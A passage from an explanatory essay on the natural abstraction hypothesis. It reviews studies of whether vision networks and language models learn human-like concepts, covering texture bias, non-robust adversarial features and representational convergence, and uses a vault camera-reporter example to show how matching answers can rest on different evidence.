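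### Which human concepts are likely to qualify

Temperature is the standard example of a natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium, any moderately large region gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and the detailed motions in regions far apart are almost independent once the temperature is known. Wentworth argues in *The Plan* that this depends little on the observer. Every collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so even a superintelligence with slightly imperfect measurements soon can't predict them. After a short time, the energy, number of particles and volume contain all the information that still helps predict the gas.

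An equilibrium gas is an unusually favourable case, though. Describing it by its energy and volume assumes an observer who interacts with it at a scale far larger than single molecules. "Temperature" also applies to a gas of photons, which has very different constituents, so the word doesn't refer to a single microscopic property for every learner to discover. A predictor could have one variable for the temperature of air and another for the temperature of light, but none that covers both.

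Rigid objects are another strong candidate. A water bottle contains a huge number of particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and a movable lid adds only a few more. Many separate patches of an image reveal where the bottle is. If any human concept is unavoidable for a predictor trained on video, it should be something like the concept of a rigid object.

Whether a concept meets the conditions depends on the data as well as the concept. A diamond and a good glass copy might look the same on a security camera, and then no part of the ordinary footage would show which one is on the pedestal. But diamond is denser than glass and conducts heat far better, so if the vault also had a scale and a thermal probe, each would distinguish the real diamond from the copy. "Real diamond" would then come much closer to meeting the conditions.

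People disagree more about social and moral concepts. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one participant listed "marriage" with "apple" and "gluon" as concepts that do not depend on the observer's mind. Another replied with the example of a couple who have had both a legal divorce and a Catholic annulment. A priest might say they were never married, while the commenter would say they were. A reader of *The Plan* raised a similar doubt about "love" and "humor", which may come much more naturally to humans than to AI systems.

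People's behavior seems to settle only part of what counts as consent. Someone who hands over a key willingly tends to behave differently afterwards from someone who is threatened into it, so a predictor of people's movements would gain from telling the two apart. But suppose a visitor got the key by lying about who he was. Two observers might agree about everything that everyone in the building will do next and still disagree about whether the owner consented. The footage then doesn't determine where to draw the line between consent and its absence, so the redundancy condition fails. Harm is similar. A broken arm leaves plenty of evidence, but whether a person is worse off overall depends on what would otherwise have happened and on what counts as good for them.

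The researcher Lucius Bushnaq made the best case for optimism in reply to Yudkowsky. He argued that people act enough like agents with goals that a good predictor of human behaviour should represent those goals, including the values that people profess and fail to live up to. He compared this with predicting students' mistakes in mathematics, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer. He thought that researchers might find these values inside the system, not that the system would adopt them. His argument depends on how much human behaviour the training data contain. Representing what people want could help a predictor trained on recordings of years of office life, but it would hardly help one trained only on recordings of a pedestal at night.

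## Do vision networks find objects and parts without human labels?

The best-studied test of whether a learner needs words to arrive at human concepts uses photographs. Researchers can train one network to name what each picture shows, train another without names, and compare their internal representations. The first network learns from labels such as "kitchen" or "mud turtle", which people have attached to more than a million pictures. Training without names is called self-supervised learning. A network might, for example, restore the colours of a black-and-white photograph or put shuffled pieces of a picture back in order. Developers can also train networks on pictures with captions, which bring in human language without a fixed list of classes.

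If the natural abstraction hypothesis holds for everyday objects, networks trained without labels should still develop internal features that respond to lamps, faces or wheels.

### Units that respond to lamps

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, proposed a way to count such concepts. They studied convolutional networks, in which each unit produces a map of how strongly it responds to every part of a picture. They also put together a collection of pictures in which people had marked more than a thousand concepts, from scenes and objects down to parts, textures and colours. For each unit they kept the strongest 0.5% of its responses over the whole collection and compared those regions with the marked ones:

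score = (area in both the unit's regions and the concept's regions) ÷ (area in either).

A unit that scored above 0.04 counted as a detector for the concept. This threshold is low. If a unit's regions and the lamp regions have the same total area, the unit passes when only about 8% of its area lies on lamps. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the order of the networks. They also asked people to check the names the method gave to interpretable units in one network. In the highest layer they tested, people accepted 71% of these names, compared with 91% of human-written names. In the lowest layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

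Some networks learned concepts without labels for them. One network, trained only to classify places, had a unit for table lamps. Another, trained to generate video without any labels, had a unit that responded to people. The lamp unit is weaker evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis than the people unit, because lamps help to identify bedrooms and humans had chosen "bedroom" as a class.

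Bau and colleagues also examined networks trained on ten self-supervised tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles, putting video frames in order and predicting the sound that goes with a scene. Interpretability varied with the training task in both the self-supervised and the label-trained networks. But like a probe, the method detects only concepts that researchers have listed in advance.

One experiment shows that a network can contain a concept that is hard to find. Bau and colleagues took the 256 units in a layer of a label-trained network and applied a random rotation, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rest of the network can undo the rotation, so the rotated version classifies pictures exactly as well as the original. But in the rotated version, 80% fewer distinct concepts matched a single unit. A simple probe would work equally well on both versions, since its weights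 can compensate for the rotation, but someone who looked at the units one by one would think most of the concepts had gone.

So a network can perform well without interpretable units. The original network had them anyway, which suggests that training favours them for some reason other than accuracy. A 2017 follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, also concludes that units are much more interpretable than one would expect if the network's axes were arbitrary.

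### Outlines and other features in DINOv2

DINOv2 is a self-supervised vision network trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images. It divides each picture into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on these lists, using 1.4 million pictures. This gave them a dictionary of 32,000 features, and most of a patch's numbers could be reproduced from just eight of them. They required each feature to stay close to lists that the network actually produces, to make the features more stable than those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

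They then trained simple classifiers on DINOv2's activity for three tasks and ranked the features by how much they contributed to each. One task was to divide a picture into regions showing different kinds of things. The 50 most important features for this task all responded along the edges of objects, such as an animal's ears, the side of a tower or the spines of a sea urchin. DINOv2 had therefore learned where objects end, without being trained on any outlines drawn by people.

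Another task was to estimate how far away each part of the scene was. Fel and colleagues altered the pictures to remove particular clues, for example by blurring away the shadows, and checked which features changed. Most of the features that were important for this task fell into three groups, one responding to perspective lines, one to shadows and one to sudden changes in the amount of fine detail. Psychologists know that people use all three as clues to depth. The network was trained only on flat images, so it seems to have learned to detect these clues because they are useful for describing pictures of a three-dimensional world.

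The features used to name the main object were less familiar. For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important features was active nearly everywhere except on the animal. When Fel and colleagues masked the animal, the feature stopped being active, so its meaning is closer to "there is a rabbit in this picture, but not here" than to "grass" or "background". They call these "Elsewhere" features. We can describe one in an English sentence but have no ordinary word for it, and someone who saw only where the feature was active would probably label it "background".

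Hundreds of other features appeared only in the registers, extra slots in the network that do not correspond to any place in the picture. These features responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur, lens distortion or the rippling patterns that light makes through water. A photographer would have names for many of these properties, but most people would not mention them when describing a photograph.

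Fel and colleagues also doubt that single directions are the best way to describe what DINOv2 represents. Their features cluster more than the standard theory behind sparse autoencoders predicts, and some come in opposite pairs, such as "white" and "black". They hypothesise that the network places each image patch relative to several sets of typical examples. A patch might be near the rabbit among animals, near brown among colours and near fluffy among textures. If so, a concept would be a region around a typical example, and an autoencoder that looks for directions would describe it imperfectly. They have described only a small part of the dictionary in detail, mostly features that matter for tasks people chose, so the rest may be even less familiar.

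### Which concepts recur across networks?

A single network might have an outline feature or a rabbit feature by accident. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 162 vision models to find which parts of their representations recur. The models differed in architecture, size, training task and data. Each processed the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each kind of object in the THINGS collection.

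The models' internal numbers are not directly comparable, because the tenth unit of one network has no particular relation to the tenth unit of another. Mahner and colleagues therefore worked with similarities. For each model they calculated how similar its activity was for every pair of pictures, which gave a large table S. They then looked for a table W, with a row for each picture and 50 columns of numbers that are never negative, such that

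S ≈ WWᵀ.

Each column is a dimension, and its numbers show how strongly each picture belongs to it. Two pictures count as similar if they have high values on the same dimensions. One dimension might have high values for pictures of food, and another for anything with stripes.

To compare two models, the researchers paired off their dimensions, one to one, so that the total agreement was as high as possible. The agreement between two dimensions, w and v, was the squared cosine of the angle between them:

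agreement = (w · v)² ÷ (|w|² |v|²).

They corrected this for the agreement that shuffled pictures would give by chance. A dimension's universality score is its average corrected agreement with its partners in the other 161 models.

The scores for the 8,100 dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. When the researchers repeated the decomposition on a single model, the new dimensions typically matched the earlier ones at 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimension was far from identical across models. Most models had some widely shared dimensions and some that hardly recurred elsewhere.

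To find out what the dimensions represented, Mahner and colleagues showed people the 64 pictures that scored highest on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. Participants said whether the pictures had a kind of object or idea in common, a visual appearance, both or neither. For the least shared dimensions, 78% of the judgments were "neither", compared with 4% for the most shared. About 80% of the most shared dimensions involved a kind of object or idea, sometimes along with a visual appearance.

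So the networks had not converged on concepts that people would find strange. The shared dimensions also fit human behaviour better than the unshared ones. The more widely shared half of each model's dimensions predicted people's answers on the odd-one-out test correctly 42% of the time on average, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. The more widely shared half was also better at predicting activity in the part of a macaque's brain that responds to objects.

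The unshared dimensions, which people mostly could not interpret, contributed as much to how the models grouped pictures as the shared ones did. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the model's table of similarities. The loss had almost no relation to how widely the dimension was shared (a correlation of 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect relation). This dependence on dimensions that people mostly could not interpret resembles the messy mismatch that worried Christiano and colleagues.

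Some of the unshared dimensions may be less unfamiliar than the ratings suggest. When most participants considered a dimension visual, those who disagreed most often chose "neither", so people may overlook subtle textures or shapes. Some dimensions also changed considerably when the researchers repeated the decomposition on the same model, which suggests that the method had divided that part of the representation somewhat arbitrarily. The models may still have unfamiliar concepts, but these two problems make it difficult to say how many.

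### Do labels explain the shared dimensions?

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor explains which dimensions recur. Architecture made no significant difference among 64 models trained on the same labelled pictures, and a larger set of labelled pictures did not make the dimensions more universal. A comparison of nine networks trained on the same collection of pictures bears directly on the role of language. Some were trained on the pictures alone, some with captions, and some in both ways. The caption-trained networks had slightly less universal dimensions than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

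With nine networks, however, only a very large difference would have been significant. Another comparison covered ten self-supervised networks with the same architecture. One group learned by methods that mostly teach a network to recognise altered versions of the same picture, and the other did tasks such as jigsaw puzzles. Their average universality differed by 1.76 standard deviations, which is large but was not significant either. The results are compatible with training objectives having a substantial effect.

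The objective clearly did matter in a larger group of networks that had identical architectures and training pictures but learned different tasks. Dimensions were more universal in networks trained to classify objects or scenes than in those trained on geometry, and least universal in networks trained on low-level tasks such as removing noise. All of these networks scored well below the typical model in the study, perhaps because their training was narrow. In a separate comparison, a network trained only on faces scored about half as high as ones trained on varied pictures of objects. A camera predictor that sees only one vault might likewise share less with other networks than a predictor trained on varied scenes.

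A more general problem is that over half of the 162 models had learned from human labels. A dimension's universality score measures its agreement with the other models, so a dimension for dogs could score well partly because many of them had been trained to label dogs. The rankings held up when the researchers took random samples of the models and when they left out families with similar architectures. But these checks do not show which dimensions would recur among self-supervised networks alone. The photographs also favour human categories, since each shows an everyday object that someone chose to photograph.

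Untrained networks help to separate what networks learn from what they would share anyway. Mahner and colleagues scored random noise, raw pixels and networks with random weights against the trained models. All three scored between 0.03 and 0.05, compared with an average of about 0.20 for the trained models. But the untrained networks agreed with one another at an average of 0.22. Similar processing of the same pictures can evidently produce common dimensions before any learning. Those dimensions mostly differed from the ones that appear after training, so learning still explains most of what the trained models share.

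The shared dimensions seem to reflect human judgments in some way. When developers trained nine models further to match people's similarity judgments, universality rose in eight of them. Common labels or a common visual world could produce this pattern, and distinguishing the two explanations would require a large set of models trained without labels.

### Can people tell what the features mean?

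Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested the features themselves on people. They compared six vision transformers, networks that divide pictures into patches. ViT-B and ViT-S were trained on pictures with human labels, CLIP and SigLIP on pictures with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 on pictures alone. ViT-S was smaller than the other five, which were about the same size. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract thousands of features from each network and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

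For each feature, a participant saw an artificial picture designed to activate it, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heat maps that showed where in those photographs it was active. In one task the participant then saw a new photograph and clicked where the feature should be. Features differ in how much of a picture they cover, so a careless click is more likely to hit some than others. To correct for this, Colin and colleagues gave 0.5 to a click on a spot with average activity. For clicks on stronger spots, the score was

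0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) ÷ (1 − m),

where p is the share of the picture with weaker activity than the clicked spot, and m is the share with activity below the average. Suppose 70% of the picture is below average and the participant clicks on a spot stronger than 94% of it. The score is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.9, or 90 on the scale in the table below.

In the other task, participants described the feature in their own words. The researchers used a model trained on images and text to measure how well each description fitted the parts of the photographs where the feature was most active. They also measured the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

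| Network | Training | Locating the feature (chance is 50) | Fit of descriptions (chance is 0.19) | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Human labels | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Human labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

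The features of CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained on captions, were not consistently easier to understand than those of the self-supervised DINO networks, as they should be if networks get recognisable concepts from language. On the locating task, CLIP scored nearly the same as DINOv3, and SigLIP nearly the same as DINOv2. CLIP and SigLIP differed from each other by about eight points, as did the two DINO networks, so captions made less difference than whatever else distinguishes these networks.

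Human labels seem to have helped more. ViT-B beat all four other networks of its size on the locating task and on both measures of description. A plausible reason is that training on labels directly rewards a network for separating the classes people chose, whereas a caption mentions many things at once. But ViT-B also learned from different data than the other four, and Colin and colleagues attribute the gap to the broad, general-purpose training those four share. The advantage of labels on the locating task also nearly disappears for the smaller ViT-S, which scored less than a point above CLIP and DINOv3.

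The best predictor of a network's scores was how tightly its features concentrated on small areas of the picture. People could understand a feature active on a wheel more easily than one spread over half the scene. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, which may explain why it did so much better than DINOv2. Colin and colleagues suggest that the more general networks may have developed "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. But these features may just be hard to pinpoint because they are spread out, which would fit the data equally well.

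Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. They felt most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 had the lowest score for locating features and the lowest agreement between descriptions. A researcher who finds a network's features easy to name may also be overestimating how well they understand them.

Colin and colleagues found no significant relation between how understandable a network's features are and how well the network classifies or segments pictures. The 2017 follow-up to *Network Dissection* had linked interpretable units to more useful representations. Colin and colleagues compared only six networks, which is too few to settle the question. Their correlations for classification were between about −0.5 and −0.6, so a real tendency for better networks to be harder to understand could easily have gone undetected.

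The choice of features may also have affected the ranking. For each of 559 photographs, the researchers tested the three features that contributed most to identifying its class in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. This procedure selects features that help with human categories and leaves out many that DINOv2 uses for other purposes. Some of the omitted features, such as those for outlines, might be easy for people to locate.

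It may also have picked out DINOv2's Elsewhere features, which Fel and colleagues found among the three most important for several ImageNet classes. A participant who saw heat maps for one of these features would probably think it marked grass or sky, and would then click on the grass in a new photograph whether or not there was a rabbit nearby. Colin and colleagues excluded features that were active on more than 10% of all patches, but an Elsewhere feature for rabbits could pass this filter because most pictures contain no rabbit. They do not report how many such features were in their sample. If there were many, DINOv2's low score would partly reflect features with a clear meaning that people are unlikely to guess from examples.

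## What do vision networks rely on that people do not?

A person and a network can both call a picture a cat, the person because of the animal's outline and the network because of its fur. Ratings of a network's features can miss this difference, since people may recognise a feature without knowing how much the network's answer depends on it. Researchers get more direct evidence by changing one aspect of a picture and checking whether the network's answer changes.

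### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture disagreed. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. In the best-known example, an elephant's wrinkled skin fills the outline of a cat. People and networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories, such as cat, elephant, clock and boat. The researchers counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

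shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers).

Suppose a network classifies 100 of these pictures, and its answer matches the shape in 15, the texture in 45 and neither in 40. Its shape bias is 15 ÷ (15 + 45) = 25%, because the calculation leaves out the other 40 answers.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. ResNet-50's top answer for the cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant". Three other networks scored between 17% and 43%. All four had correctly classified the original objects and textures, so their answers on those images had not revealed the difference.

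Networks probably rely on texture because they could do well on the training task without learning whole shapes. A network that could only examine patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show a whole animal, had the correct ImageNet label among its top five answers 70% of the time. To test this explanation, Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The same architecture could therefore learn to rely on either texture or shape, depending on which better predicted the labels in its training data.

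### How later models score

In 2023, a Google vision transformer with 22 billion parameters came closer to human shape bias than any model reported before it (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*). Three image generators soon did better, although they were smaller and had learned from less data. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) tested them as classifiers and found a shape bias of 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also finds that generative models lean towards shape and traditional convolutional networks towards texture, with large differences between kinds of object.

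Larger models don't reliably come closer to people in shape bias. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested models that answer questions about pictures and found no clear relation between shape bias and the size of their language model. GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 model, had one of the lowest scores. The three image generators had also learned from pictures with captions, so we can't tell from their high scores what a predictor would learn without language. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) instead attributes shape-based vision to training on pictures that mimic how human vision develops.

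### Was it texture at all?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the original test was unfair to the networks. The repainted pictures carried over colours and bits of outline along with the texture. The texture also filled the background, so the pictures contained much more texture than shape. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

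Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. To weaken texture, they smoothed fine detail while keeping most edges. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

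| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| DeiT, a vision transformer trained on labels | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 |
| CLIP, trained on captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks depend mainly on local shape. But by their own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture in a picture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. We would therefore expect the shuffle to do more damage even to a network that used both cues equally. The comparison with people is safer, because people and networks saw the same altered pictures. The basic ResNet-50 lost more accuracy than people did under all three changes. CLIP was nearly indistinguishable from people, and DeiT, which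 was trained without captions, came close.

In the same study, ResNet-50 networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. A predictor trained on vault footage might rely on some other cue that happens to work well on that footage.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to the formula for shape bias as well as the pictures. A network that names the shape in 8% of the pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same shape bias as one that manages 80% and 20%, though the first network barely recognises either. Kim, Lee and colleagues built a new test whose pictures each show a clear shape or a clear texture. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one. DINOv2, which learned without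 labels or captions, preferred shape. Because the new pictures show one cue at a time, the test measures how well a network can use each cue, not which it would follow if the two conflicted.

A network could also prefer shape without recognising whole objects, since parts such as an ear or a hoof have shapes too. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues tested for this in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), using pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network got credit only if it named both correctly, which would happen less than 2% of the time by chance.

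ResNet-50 succeeded on 17% of the pairs, and a version of DINOv2 on 61%. The best of the 86 models came close to human performance, and these were all either self-supervised or trained with language. A vision transformer trained on labels scored 24%, while SigLIP, trained on captions, scored 78%, though the two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet. When Doshi and colleagues stopped each patch in DINOv2's middle layers from using information from more than two patches away, its score dropped sharply. Its success therefore depended on combining distant parts of the picture.

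Training on repainted pictures raised shape bias a lot but hardly changed performance on the anagrams. The 81% shape bias that Geirhos and colleagues obtained from ResNet-50 may therefore overstate how closely its vision resembled ours. DINOv2's result is more encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because it suggests a network can learn to recognise whole objects from unlabelled pictures.

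### Patterns that people cannot see

Networks also use patterns that, unlike texture, people cannot see. These patterns make possible many adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, suggested that the alterations work because they change something that really does help to classify pictures. They treated a feature as any function f that assigns a number to a picture x, scaled so that its average is zero. If the label y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, then f is useful when

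average of y × f(x) > 0.

It is robust if it stays useful after an adversary makes the worst small change δ to each picture:

average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ) > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust.

A feature can predict the label well and still be invisible to people. Suppose pictures have 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and each pixel is on average 0.005 brighter than normal in pictures of cats and 0.005 darker in pictures of dogs. Individual pixels vary independently at random with a standard deviation of 0.1, so nobody would notice the difference. But the average over all the pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.1 ÷ √10,000 = 0.001. The averages for cats and dogs are therefore centered five standard deviations above and below normal, and a network that computes the average can tell them apart almost perfectly. If an adversary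 darkens every pixel in a cat picture by 0.01, this feature will indicate a dog instead.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features:

1. They trained an ordinary network on labelled pictures.
2. They gave each training picture a new target class. A picture of a dog might get the target "cat".
3. They adjusted the picture's pixels, within a small limit, to make the network classify it as the target. It still looked like a dog to people.
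4. They labelled the altered picture "cat".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered pictures, which all looked mislabelled to people.
6. They tested the new network on normal, unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

In one version, the target classes were chosen at random. In the other, each original class always had the same target, so every dog was labeled "cat". The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and a simplified version of ImageNet.

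| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal simplified ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The version with fixed targets is the harder test, because a network that learned what people see in those pictures would label every dog a cat and do worse than guessing on normal pictures. The new network was right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing. To classify a normal cat correctly, it must have used something that the altered dogs shared with real cats but that people could not see. The test pictures were unaltered, so these patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues therefore took them to be real predictive structure in the data, not accidents of the first network's training.

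They also trained five kinds of network on the altered pictures. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the networks that had learned most from these pictures. Different networks apparently pick up many of the same patterns that people can't see. Predictors can thus converge on features that people don't use, a possibility that the natural abstraction hypothesis needs to rule out.

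### Are these patterns real features?

Gabriel Goh replied that the version with random targets leaks a little visible information about the target class, enough to explain a small part of the accuracy. This leak doesn't explain the result with fixed targets, where the visible information points to the wrong answer. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool a network, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about normal pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can have more than one cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls those that don't directly use non-robust features "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one trained network.

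Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) pose a more serious challenge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They tested whether non-robust features help networks that learn without labels. They made one set of pictures that kept mainly the non-robust features of a label-trained network, and another that kept mainly robust ones. They then trained new networks on each set in four ways: with labels, by matching altered versions of the same picture, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise. Probes measured how much the networks trained without labels had learned.

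On CIFAR-10, networks trained on robust features kept at least 79% of the accuracy they would have had with the original pictures, whichever learning method was used. Networks trained on non-robust features kept as little as 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one learning method and are not real features of the world.

The result is partly reassuring about the SmartVault's camera predictor, which also learns without labels. The made-up example suggests why the result might hold. A network scored on its labels can reach almost perfect accuracy by tracking the faint difference in brightness. If the network is instead scored on its predictions of individual pixels, knowing that difference reduces its average squared error by only about 0.25%. Learning where the animal's edges are would reduce the error much more.

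But networks trained without labels have non-robust features of their own. In an appendix, Li and colleagues extracted such features from a network that had learned by matching altered versions of pictures. Using these features alone, a new network trained the same way reached 60% accuracy, while label-trained networks reached 19%, and networks trained to fill in patches or remove noise reached 10% and 14%. Similarly, adversarial examples made for label-trained networks usually worked on label-trained networks with a different architecture, but seldom on networks trained in a different way.

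I would not take this to settle whether the features are "real".

### Does robust training help?

A pattern can occur in real photographs and predict their labels even if only one way of learning uses it. A developer who wants a network to share human concepts would still like it to stop relying on such patterns. The usual method is adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures altered to fool it. This makes non-robust features less useful during training. The robust features that remain look more familiar to people, with recognisable edges and combinations of colours, whereas non-robust features look like noise.

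Adversarial training doesn't seem to make networks recognise objects the way people do, though. Doshi and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training raised shape bias but left performance on the anagrams unchanged. Kim and colleagues tested 12 adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and found that they relied no more on shape or texture than the ordinary version. Robust features also don't reliably protect other networks from attack. When Li and colleagues trained a network without labels on pictures containing mainly robust features, it classified only 0.23% of pictures correctly under a strong attack.

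Scale has mixed effects on shape bias, and a high shape bias is weak evidence about whether a network uses patterns that people cannot see. A larger network could classify the pictures with elephant skin by their outlines and still use faint differences in brightness when no other cue conflicts with them.

### Same answer, different evidence

A network can identify cats well in ordinary photographs while relying on evidence that no person would accept as being about cats. The network that Ilyas and colleagues trained with fixed targets is an extreme case, since every picture labeled "cat" in its training data looked like something else to people. Agreement on ordinary pictures therefore doesn't show that a network and a person share a concept.

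However, two observers can use different evidence and still share a concept. One birdwatcher may recognise a nightingale by its song and another by its plumage, but both mean the same bird. If the first birdwatcher learns that the song came from a loudspeaker, they will agree that there was no nightingale, because the song was only a clue. A network's concept of a cat is closer to ours if it also treats fur or faint patterns as clues, and changes its answer when better evidence contradicts them. ResNet-50 failed this test when it called the cat an elephant.

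The same problem could affect a reporter in the SmartVault. Suppose the real diamond scatters light and leaves a faint pattern across the camera's pixels, and the reporter learns to answer "yes, the diamond is there" whenever the pattern is present. Its answers would match people's on every ordinary night. But it would still answer "yes" if a thief left a glass copy that scattered light the same way, and it might answer "no" if someone changed the lens while the diamond was still there.

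Developers can look for such failures by separating the clues, as Geirhos and colleagues did with shape and texture. People already knew about both of those clues, but developers have to find an invisible pattern before they can test for it. Searching for small changes that flip the reporter's answer will reveal some of these patterns, but a reporter that passes could still depend on a clue that the search didn't alter.

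## Do image models and language models end up with the same representation?

DINOv2 learned to recognise rabbits from pictures alone, and a language model can learn about them from text alone. If the two models represent rabbits in the same way, the language model probably didn't need human writers to give it the concept. A match would favour the natural abstraction hypothesis over the inheritance argument, because the two sets of training data share little except the world they describe and the people who photographed and wrote about it.

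Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that such matches are becoming closer. They surveyed many cases in which different networks had come to represent data more similarly, and reported that as vision models and language models get larger, they become more alike in which items they represent as similar. They conjectured that models trained on different kinds of data will converge on a shared statistical model of reality, and named the idea after Plato, who held that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms. Their reasons overlap with the theoretical case for natural abstractions. According to the summary in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), larger networks tend towards simple solutions, and every extra task rules out some representations that would otherwise have worked.

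It is less clear what the models are supposed to converge on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) makes this complaint, although it accepts that representations do align. Huh and colleagues' answer uses pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))].

Suppose umbrellas appear in 10% of scenes, wet pavements in 10%, and both together in 5%. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in only 1% of scenes, so their PMI is log 5. In the ideal representation, the dot product of the two events' vectors equals this value. A model could learn the same value from pictures or from text if both showed the events together equally often. But photographs of rain usually show wet pavements, while writers seldom mention them, so image and text models may learn different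 values.

### Counting shared neighbours

Like Mahner and colleagues, Huh and colleagues compared which items each model places close together, rather than the models' internal numbers. They gave the image model 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave the language model the captions.

For each item i, let A be the set of its k nearest neighbours according to the image model, and B the set of its k nearest neighbours according to the language model. Then

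overlap for item i = (number of items in both A and B) ÷ k.

For each item, the overlap is the fraction of its k nearest neighbours that the two models share, and the mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average overlap across all items. Suppose k is 2 and the item is a dalmatian. The image model might place its picture nearest to those of a poodle and a zebra, and the language model might place its caption nearest to those of the poodle and a fire engine, because dalmatians used to live at fire stations. Only the poodle is in both sets, so the dalmatian's overlap is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5.

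Two unrelated models would score about k ÷ n, where k is the number of neighbours compared and n is the number of items. Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours and 1,024 items, so the chance score is 10 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.0098. At that level, there is about one shared neighbour for every ten pairs of picture and caption.

### Larger models can look more alike by accident

Other similarity measures have a less convenient chance level. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways larger models can score higher without being more alike.

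A model's width, the number of values it uses to describe each item, can inflate similarity scores. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, compares the overall layout of two representations. Its score for two unrelated representations grows roughly in proportion to their width divided by the number of items, so wide models seem to match. Depth can also inflate the scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 24 and 32 layers require 768 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance, and deeper models require more.

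Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions, so that each picture is paired with the wrong text. They repeat the whole comparison many times on shuffled pairs, including the search for the best layers, and find the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is

(observed score − τ) ÷ (1 − τ),

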